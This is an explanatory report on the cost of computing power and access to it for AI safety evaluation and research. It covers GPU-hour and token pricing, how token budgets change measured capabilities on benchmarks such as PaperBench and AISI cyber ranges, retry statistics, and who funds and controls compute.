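# Access to Compute for AI Safety Evaluation and Research

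## What is compute, and how is it used in AI safety work?

Compute is the computing power that people use to train, run or study artificial intelligence (AI) models. A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and hold far more compute than the universities, nonprofits and government bodies that want to examine those models. What outsiders can learn about a frontier model therefore depends partly on who gives them access to computers, which computers they can use, and for how long.

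AI safety work takes two main forms. In a capability evaluation, testers measure what a model can do, especially things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Safety researchers try to understand models or make them less likely to cause harm, often by changing a model to see how its behaviour shifts.

### Chips, GPU-hours and tokens

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that specialists use the word "compute" for AI chips, for the number of calculations the chips perform, and for the hardware and software as a whole. An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for computer graphics, suit this work because they carry out many calculations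 at once. Google makes its own equivalent, the tensor processing unit. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, is no longer the newest AI chip, but people still use it as a reference for prices.

Public programmes usually grant computing time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so eight GPUs for three hours and one GPU for a day both come to 24 GPU-hours. The two are not always interchangeable, because the weights of a large model do not fit in the memory of one GPU. A researcher with a single GPU cannot load such a model whole, however long the grant lasts.

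People who use a model over the internet rarely see GPU-hours. They send requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program communicate with another, and the provider counts tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. Providers charge one rate for the tokens a model reads and a higher rate for the tokens it writes. These rates vary widely between models. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an accounting of what tests of AI models cost, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. A job that reads ten million tokens and writes one million would cost $225 on Claude Opus 4.1 and $1.40 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. An evaluator can therefore infer little about the bill from a token count alone, and even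 less about the chips used.

### Training a model and running it

Developers train a model by showing it examples and adjusting its weights when it makes mistakes. Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues write that this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers later fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples, which takes much less compute, for example to improve its medical knowledge or to teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

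Running a trained model, called inference, does not change its weights. A single answer uses almost no compute compared with a training run, but some uses need a great deal of inference. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act on a computer, may take hundreds of steps over one task. The compute a model uses while working on a task is called test-time compute. Bengio and colleagues observe that since January 2025, improvements in models have come increasingly from fine-tuning and similar methods and from extra test-time compute, and less from size alone. This matters for evaluators because they pay for test-time compute with every test, whereas a developer pays for pre-training once.

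Anyone who wants to retrain a model freely or examine its internal workings also needs its weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so researchers can download them and work on any sufficiently large computer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders can do only what the developer allows, no matter how many chips they rent.

### What a GPU-hour costs

Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run gives GPU-hours, and multiplying GPU-hours by the hourly rental price gives the cost in dollars. Hugging Face assumed a price of $2.50 per H100-hour in April 2026. Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, put the price at $3.28 on 7 September 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*).

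Take a standard server with eight H100s, rented for one week:

- 8 chips × 168 hours = 1,344 GPU-hours
- 1,344 GPU-hours × $3.28 = about $4,410

At $2.50 the same week would cost $3,360. A $10,000 grant buys 4,000 H100-hours at $2.50, but only about 3,050 at $3.28. Pre-training a model on 50,000 H100s for sixty days would take 72 million GPU-hours and cost about $236 million at the September price. This is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' statement that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

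Newer chips do more work in an hour and cost more. 정 gives $4.56 an hour for Nvidia's H200 and $6.75 for its B200, while Hugging Face priced the A10, a small chip that several tests use, at $1.50. A promise of 10,000 GPU-hours is therefore hard to value unless the funder names the chip.

The September price is already a little old, and H100 rents had swung between the mid-$2 range and above $3 in the thirty days before it. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. But *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that over 2026 as a whole, GPU rents rose while token prices plunged, and attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A safety team on a fixed grant could buy more answers from models at the end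 of the year than at the start, but fewer hours on a GPU of its own. Researchers who retrain models lose the most, because they need the chips themselves.

### One capability evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether an AI agent can do part of an AI researcher's job. Safety testers care about this because agents that do research on their own could advance AI development faster than anyone can check the results.

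To set the task, people chose twenty papers from the 2024 edition of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, for the agent to replicate from scratch, and split the marking into 8,316 criteria. This stage takes a lot of expert labour and hardly any compute.

The agent then needs tools, so evaluators wrap the model in a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Bringing out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, retries or further training is called elicitation, and a poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak. The scaffold also affects how much compute the test uses. Hugging Face found that small scaffold choices can multiply costs tenfold. In PaperBench, each attempt uses an A10 GPU for 12 hours, so attempting all twenty papers once takes 240 GPU-hours.

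While the agent works on that small chip, the model runs on much larger ones, usually in a data centre that its developer owns or rents, and every step uses tokens. Running the model accounts for most of the cost. Hugging Face puts the cost of a full PaperBench evaluation of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, at about $9,500, of which the 240 hours on the A10 account for only $360. The model o1-preview read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million in a single pass through MLE-Bench, another OpenAI test, in which agents enter 75 past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. That pass also took 1,800 GPU-hours on A10s.

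A single attempt at each task is weak evidence, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight runs. Eight attempts at every paper would raise PaperBench's GPU time from 240 hours to 1,920 and increase token use in proportion.

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop an attempt. They may limit the time, the money, or the number of tokens the model can use on a task, which is called a token budget. ResearchGym, which tests whether agents can beat the results of published papers, allows $10 of model use and 12 to 24 hours on one GPU per task. Some tests need a lot of compute whatever the token budget. RE-Bench, built by the evaluation organisation METR, gives agents eight hours in each of seven research environments with one to six H100s,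 so a full pass takes 56 to 336 H100-hours even if the agent writes very little.

The last step is grading. If a task has one right answer, a short program can check it at almost no cost. Grading PaperBench requires judgement, so a second model, o3-mini, compares each submission with the criteria, which takes more inference. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost over twelve times as much. OpenAI also made a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, for groups that cannot afford the full test. It skips running the agent's code, which halves the cost of the attempts and cuts the cost of grading by 85%. Testers can then see whether the code looks right, but not whether it reproduces the paper's results.

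### A safety experiment that retrains a model

Suppose a researcher has a new method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and wants to know whether it will still refuse after someone tries to train that behavior away. She downloads an open-weight model, sends it a few thousand dangerous and harmless requests, and has another model grade the replies. Generating the replies and grading them are both inference. She then fine-tunes the model with her method, and fine-tunes it again, as an attacker would, on examples of complying with harmful requests. Both rounds of fine-tuning are training. She then repeats the original test and compares the scores.

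Suppose the fine-tuning takes six hours on eight H100s. That is 48 GPU-hours, or about $157 at the September price, which many university groups could afford. But one run would show very little. She also needs to attack a model with the standard recipe for comparison. She should try several learning rates, which control how much each batch of examples changes the weights, and repeat each run from different random starting points to check that the result wasn't luck. With two recipes, four learning rates and three starting points, she needs 24 runs, which take 1,152 GPU-hours and cost about $3,800, not including testing.

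Comparisons also increase the compute needed in other fields that train models. According to Hugging Face, a single training run on The Well, a collection of physics simulations for machine learning, takes 12 hours on one H100. Assessing one new model design takes 80 such runs, or 960 H100-hours.

### Who does the work

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train frontier models, test them before release and employ many safety researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models and funds outside research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates models for the US government.

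Outside government, METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for signs that models deceive their users or developers. Universities do much of the openly published research, often on models they can download. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and the specialist firm CoreWeave rent chips in their data centres to AI companies and researchers. Google both trains frontier models and rents chips to others.

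### Five ways to get compute

A researcher can get compute by five routes, and each puts the decision in different hands.

| Route | Who decides | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | The university, nonprofit or agency that buys them | The owner |
| An allocation on a public machine | A government programme, often through a review panel | The programme, or the government that funds it |
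| Rented or donated cloud time | The renter, within the provider's terms; for a gift, the donor | The cloud provider or the donor |
| API credits | The model's developer, or a cloud partner or funder that pays for them | The developer, which can close an account or retire a model |
| Working inside a company | The company's managers | The same managers |

Owning chips gives the most independence. The owner can run an unpopular experiment, or keep a machine idle for urgent ones, without asking anyone's permission. But the owner also has to pay the full price upfront, find electricity and engineers, and bear the loss in value as the chips age. Few safety groups can buy enough chips to work with the largest open-weight models.

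Public compute costs researchers little or nothing. The main examples are the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that connects researchers with public and donated compute, and the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which comprises the UK's public AI supercomputers and cloud capacity. Researchers typically apply with a project and receive a fixed number of GPU-hours to use by a set date. This suits a planned study better than an urgent test in the week before a model's release. Cloud time is quicker to arrange, but the renter pays more whenever prices rise, and a donor who funds it can choose which projects to support.

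API credits are prepaid or donated use of a model on computers that its developer chooses. They are enough for many evaluations and are often the only way an outsider can use a closed model. They do not usually let a researcher inspect the model's internals, and they allow retraining only where the developer sells it as a service. Model access is what an outsider may do with a model, from querying it to running it without safeguards or altering its weights. A large gift of credits does not necessarily expand that access.

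Employees of an AI company can have access to both chips and model weights, including the weights of unreleased models. But they work on problems their employer agrees to fund, and may need its permission to publish.

Many projects combine routes to compute. An evaluator who runs PaperBench on a closed model needs A10 GPUs from a cloud provider and tokens from the model's developer, and either supplier can stop the test.

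## How does the compute budget change what an evaluation finds?

An AI agent may fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because it ran out of tokens, and the score is the same either way. The strongest technical argument for giving evaluators more compute is that an under-funded test can miss a dangerous ability, which somebody with more money can then find after the model's release. In 2026, AISI published several studies of how much the budget affects results. The effect is large for hacking tasks and small or absent in some other fields.

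### The capability curve

Suppose an evaluator sets an agent a hundred tasks and records how many tokens it has used by the time it solves each one. Plotting the share of tasks solved against the tokens used gives a capability curve, the central idea of AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. Where the curve is flat, more tokens would add little, at least with the same tools and prompts. If the curve is still rising when the evaluator stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

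Until late 2025, a tight budget had little effect on what evaluators found, because most agents soon drifted off task and made no good use of extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes how that changed. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and receives the result. AISI also used a tool that condenses the earlier part of a session when it grows too long for the model to process, and Irregular did something similar. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while older models benefited less from the extra budget.

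About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. In the 71-task version of the suite that AISI used in a later paper, that would be only five or six tasks. But the tasks that needed the larger budget included some of the harder ones, which matter most for finding out whether a model is dangerous.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If the trend continued, gaining another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. An evaluator may therefore run out of money while the success rate is still rising.

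### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can use extra tokens to let one attempt run longer, which gives the agent time to explore, notice its mistakes and fix them. She can also use them to start the task afresh several times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

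| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

An evaluator who makes ten attempts at a task with a 1% success rate will see no success about 90% of the time, and may conclude that the model cannot do it. With 300 attempts, the evaluator will see at least one success about 95% of the time. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts and costs c/p on average. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure what agents can do, gives c/p as the expected cost of a correct answer when retries are independent.

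The formula applies to one task at a time, so it can't be applied to a benchmark's average score. A score of 5% could mean that the model has a 5% chance on every task, and twenty attempts at each would then solve about 64% of them. It could also mean a 10% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest, and twenty attempts would then solve only 44%. Retries also help only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. Someone using a model to steal a file can check whether they have it, but a patient who gets ten different diagnoses doesn't know which to believe.

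An evaluator with 50 million tokens can use them on one long attempt at a task or on twenty short attempts of 2.5 million each. If the task takes at least 10 million tokens, all twenty short attempts will fail. If each short attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of the twenty will succeed 88% of the time, and a single long attempt would rarely do better. The evaluator can't know in advance which kind of task she has.

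### Where extra tokens help

The widest of AISI's studies, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), tests this on seven benchmarks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on the five outside cybersecurity. In TerminalBench, an agent does jobs by typing commands, and in SWE-Bench Pro, it makes changes to real software. FrontierMath covers advanced mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench uses doctors' criteria to mark answers in medical conversations.

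Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The study also reuses AISI's data from two cyber tests, which brings the total to 12 models, though only two took all seven benchmarks.

The table gives the average gain when the budget rose from its usual level to the level tested. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. The last column compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together use the same number of tokens.

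| Benchmark | Usual tokens per attempt | Tokens tested | Gain, in percentage points | Success with one attempt → ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% → 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% → 61% |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% → 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% → 70% |
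| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% → 78% |

Results vary a lot around the averages. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the FrontierMath gain at 11.7 ± 11.0 points, based on only twelve problems.

The two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, gained little here, but AISI wrote in July that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. The results differ because the budgets started at different levels. Some evaluators already allow 7 million tokens on TerminalBench or 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and most of the improvement comes before those levels. Going beyond them adds almost nothing, but an evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens misses a good deal of the improvement.

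On HealthBench, every model's performance levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. Results on Humanity's Last Exam fit that explanation: resubmitting answers raised success by 25.2 points when the software reported whether an answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Outside a test, the right answer is rarely known in advance. McFadyen and colleagues point out that such feedback is most realistic where something else can verify the result, as with code or formal proofs.

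Fresh attempts raised scores on HealthBench more than on any other benchmark, even though longer attempts did not raise them. Part of that gain is artificial, because the calculation gives credit for the best of ten answers, while a patient would have to pick one. Splitting the budget into several attempts tended to help newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

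The curves slightly overstate performance. A task counts as solved once the model submits a right answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so the curves can't fall. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Extra reasoning can also hurt performance. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that it may amplify distractions or get a model stuck in loops.

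Readers often cannot tell where on the curve a published score was taken. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources for the five benchmarks, including research papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, and found no token budget in 42 of them (69%).

### A 20-hour task at 10 and 100 million tokens

The clearest example of how a small budget can hide an ability comes from AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, a simulated computer network on which agents practise attacks. The range has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. No model finished it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would have reported that no model could finish the range.

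In April 2026, with a budget of 100 million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more.

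AISI tested a newer version of the same model a month later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. By McFadyen and colleagues' measure, the newer version's curve on The Last Ones had gone flat by 100 million tokens, at a high average number of steps. The curve for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models they compared, had also gone flat, probably because the model was stuck. The other three were still improving. An evaluator therefore has to look at the level at which a curve goes flat, as well as whether it does.

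Linus Folkerts and colleagues described the range in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). In a passage that METR quotes, they argue that newer models get more out of their early tokens and have deeper specialist skills, which determine whether a model stalls or keeps going.

Long runs are expensive, so AISI made fewer of them, which makes the comparison between budgets uneven. Three of the older models had 15 attempts at up to 10 million tokens but only five at up to 100 million. A model with a 10% chance of completing the range on each attempt would fail all five attempts 59% of the time.

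The token limit makes models look weaker than they are, but the range makes them look stronger, because it has no active defenders and doesn't penalize an agent for setting off an alarm. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert somebody, so the attempts are no longer independent and the formula for k attempts overestimates the chance of success. AISI has since built a harder range without a deliberately planted way in, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs with its safeguards off, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

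### Longer tasks need more tokens

Why should a budget of 10 million tokens be enough for some tasks and hopeless for others? Much of the answer seems to be length. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, found the cheapest successful run by any model on each, and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person needs. The relationship is roughly a power law:

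tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here a is a constant. If b is 1.0, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about five times as many. For each task, AISI used the successful run that used the fewest tokens, so wasteful runs do not explain the pattern.

A fixed compute budget runs out on the longest tasks first, while short tasks still get a full attempt. A small budget is therefore worse than lowering performance equally on every task, because it cuts off the tasks that would show how much a model can do on its own. On MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

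AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These grow faster than the fitted law. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so even with b at 1.0 the law multiplies the tokens by 60, while the round figures multiply them by about a thousand. The round figures give a sense of scale but are too rough for setting a budget.

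Human time is an imperfect guide to how many tokens an agent needs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compares human ratings of difficulty with the tokens agents used on 500 software tasks, and finds a rank correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the two orders match exactly. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. The study measures total token use rather than the fewest tokens needed to succeed, and most of its tasks are short, so a weaker link is to be expected. Even so, the result is a reason for caution in setting the budget for a particular task from the time it would take a human.

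The newest models also fit the pattern less well. AISI's cyber suite has six tasks that it estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. In the May tests, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens, although AISI's round figures imply that each task should need far more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Either the newest models need fewer tokens for the same work or the estimates of human time are too high. AISI has only a few human timings for these six tasks, and it warns that the minimum number of tokens may change as models improve.

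### How fast models appear to improve

AISI tracks progress with the 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on cyber tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models at this budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

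In July AISI re-estimated the horizons with a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and those of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one. A government that planned its defences around the four-month figure would overestimate how long it had to prepare.

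The 14-hour figure deserves some caution because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. AISI also wrote in May that, without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. The July figures come from a statistical model that can extend the curve past the longest task. They are good evidence that the horizon rises with the budget, but weaker evidence that it is 14 hours rather than 10 or 20.

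AISI keeps the small cap of 2.5 million tokens for this purpose because it makes results comparable over time and stops the best models from all scoring close to 100%. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. Scores under this cap can help to rank models, but they would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe to release.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests why newer models gain more from a large budget. Developers train reasoning models with a maximum amount of compute per problem. The first such models, like OpenAI's o1, seem to have stopped improving when users gave them more than that maximum. Some recent models keep improving well past it. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and thinks developers began to master it only within the past year. If he is right, even a developer cannot infer a model's limits from its performance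 in training. Outsiders have even less information, since they don't know how much compute the developer used per task.

Findings differ on whether newer models make better use of each token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. Returns diminish, and performance eventually levels off in every release period it examined. But newer models start with higher performance and level off at larger budgets. Either way, last year's budget may be too small to reach the point where this year's models level off. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

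### Can cheap runs forecast expensive ones?

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains why it is risky to measure success at small budgets and extrapolate to larger ones, even if success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget. On any one task, successful runs tend to use similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success stays low at first and then climbs over a fairly narrow range of budgets. The curve for a whole benchmark looks smooth because different tasks reach that range at different budgets. A run that ends before the climb begins gives almost no evidence about whether the chance of success would rise with a larger budget.

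Short runs are still useful for some questions. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs capped at a million tokens each, or at most 20 million tokens in total. The full evaluation had five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion in total. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. This limitation is especially serious for dangerous-capability tests, where the evaluator wants to know whether the model can do something that no earlier model could.

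*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) shows that a forecasting method can look reliable in one test and fail in another. It uses a set of measurement runs to predict how often models will prove mathematical statements when they have more compute. For Muse, a Meta model, with two parallel attempts per trial, the method predicted 77.3 successes out of 171 and the model achieved 77. With four attempts, it predicted 78.5 and the model achieved 93. The forecast with two attempts was also too low at the smallest budget checked, where it predicted 57.7 successes and the model achieved 68. Both large errors were underestimates, which would be the less safe direction in a test of dangerous abilities.

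Another problem with substituting short runs for long ones is that agents may plan differently if they know their budget, just as a person with a day for a job plans it differently from someone with a week. If they do, the first million tokens of a long run are not equivalent to a run with a million-token limit. METR recommends telling agents the budget and the scoring rule, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

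Evaluators can save compute more safely by making fewer attempts where the answer is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, from August 2026, introduces a free tool that stops making attempts once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's tests, it cut 57% to 97% of planned attempts without affecting the scores. When a model seems to succeed less than 1% of the time, the tool collects more data before stopping, because a rare success may be exactly what the test is meant to find. AISI tried it on public benchmarks of mathematics, science questions and writing, where attempts are short. The tool doesn't shorten the attempts that remain, and some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

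To choose where to stop each attempt, Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for someone who wants successes cheaply, but a determined attacker may be willing to pay more. AISI is therefore also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve has stopped getting harder as compute increases. Finding that point for a new model still requires paying for runs that go past it.

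## What does it cost to evaluate a frontier model, and who can pay?

Evaluating one model once can cost less than a dollar or more than $10,000, depending on the test. The total reaches six figures when evaluators compare several models and repeat the runs often enough to trust the results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, collected the public figures in an April 2026 article on Hugging Face.

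For AI agents, the main example in that collection is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who run it, tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. This covered each combination of model and benchmark only once, and running each eight times would cost about $320,000. The HAL team has paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

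The last column below multiplies Hugging Face's figures by eight.

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Run once | Run eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | One agent on all tasks | $8–$2,829 | $62–$22,632 |
| RE-Bench (chips only) | One agent in 7 research environments | $140–$840 | $1,120–$6,720 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 competitions | about $5,500 | about $44,000 |
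| PaperBench | One agent on 20 papers | about $9,500 | about $76,000 |
| HAL | 9 models on 9 benchmarks | about $40,000 | about $320,000 |

The success rate on τ-bench is 60% for a single run but 25% for eight in a row. If every task had the same 60% chance of success on each independent run, an agent would pass all eight only 1.7% of the time. The higher figure means that agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally, and one run per task cannot reveal this difference. Evaluators can save money by repeating the unpredictable tasks more often than the rest, but they need a few repeats to identify them.

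### Tests that train models

PaperBench costs about $8,000 in agent tokens and $1,320 for grading, so cheaper tokens would reduce most of its cost. They would help much less on a test in which the agent has to train its own models.

MLE-Bench gives the agent 24 hours on an A10 GPU for each competition to train the model whose predictions it will submit. Hugging Face estimates that the 1,800 GPU-hours cost $2,700, about half the total cost of one pass with o1-preview. The evaluator would have to pay for the GPU time even if OpenAI provided the tokens for free. Testing six models three times each would cost nearly $100,000.

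RE-Bench needs fewer GPU-hours but better chips. One pass takes 56 to 336 H100-hours, which cost $140 to $840 at $2.50 an hour, or $184 to $1,102 at the September price of $3.28, excluding tokens. METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts for comparison with the agents. At up to eight hours each, these took up to 568 hours of skilled work, and the experts needed chips too.

### How far can evaluators shorten a test?

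Testing models was already expensive before agents. In 2022, researchers at Stanford released HELM, which tests language models on 42 scenarios. Commercial models cost between $85 and $10,926 each to test, and testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000. Perlitz and colleagues then found that they could cut the compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking. Their method gives every model a test that uses little compute, and gives only the leading models a detailed one.

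This works because HELM is a static test, with fixed questions that the model answers separately. Many of the questions add little information because nearly all models get them right or nearly all get them wrong. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, its score on a random sample of 100 has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. tinyBenchmarks reduces this error by choosing the questions. It uses item response theory, a technique from school testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Using 100 of the 14,000 questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, it estimates a model's full score with an error of about 2%.

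Agent tests have far fewer tasks to cut. PaperBench has 20, and SWE-bench Verified Mini, a software test, has 50. Each task is long, and the result can change from one run to the next. The best shortening method that Hugging Face reports keeps only the tasks that agents have solved 30% to 70% of the time and cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

That filter suits a leaderboard better than a safety test because it removes tasks that almost no model solves. Those tasks do little to help rank models correctly, but they matter most to an evaluator looking for a dangerous new ability.

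Tests that involve training models can hardly be shortened, because the evaluator scores the trained model and each one takes its full training time. One way around this is to do all the training in advance. NAS-Bench-101, a test of methods for designing neural networks, used over 100 years of computing time on Google's tensor processing units to train the candidate designs, so that later users could look up the results. This approach requires a list of every possible design, which nobody can write for an agent that is free to try its own ideas.

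### A budget for a thousand attempts

An evaluator who wants ten attempts at each of 100 tasks needs 1,000 attempts. If she uses Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, she pays $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI charges the same rates for GPT-6.2 Astra (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026).

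Agents read far more tokens than they write. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a set of results from an independent testing firm, lists 28.3 billion tokens read and 275 million written, so it is reasonable to assume that the model writes 1% of the tokens. The table compares limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt, assuming every attempt reaches its limit.

| | 2.5 million per attempt | 50 million per attempt |
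|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 2.5 billion | 50 billion |
| Reading, at $8 per million | $19,800 | $396,000 |
| Writing, at $40 per million | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total at full price** | **$20,800** | **$416,000** |
| Total if 95% of the text read is repeated | about $2,700 | about $54,200 |

The last row is much lower because most of an agent's input repeats text from earlier steps. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the scaffold resends the whole session each time. If each of n steps adds t tokens, the model reads t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. Only nt of them are new, a share of 2/(n + 1). At 2,500 tokens per step, an agent has read about 2.5 million tokens after 44 steps, of which 4.4% are new, and about 49 million after 198 steps, of which 1% are new. Assuming 95% repetition is therefore about right for the short attempts and conservative for the long ones.

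Providers can store their processing of earlier text (caching) and charge less when the same text is sent again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for repeated text instead of $8, a discount of almost 98%, but charges $10 for text that it stores for the first time. Each attempt of 50 million tokens then costs about $9 for repeated text, $25 for new text and $20 for the text the model writes.

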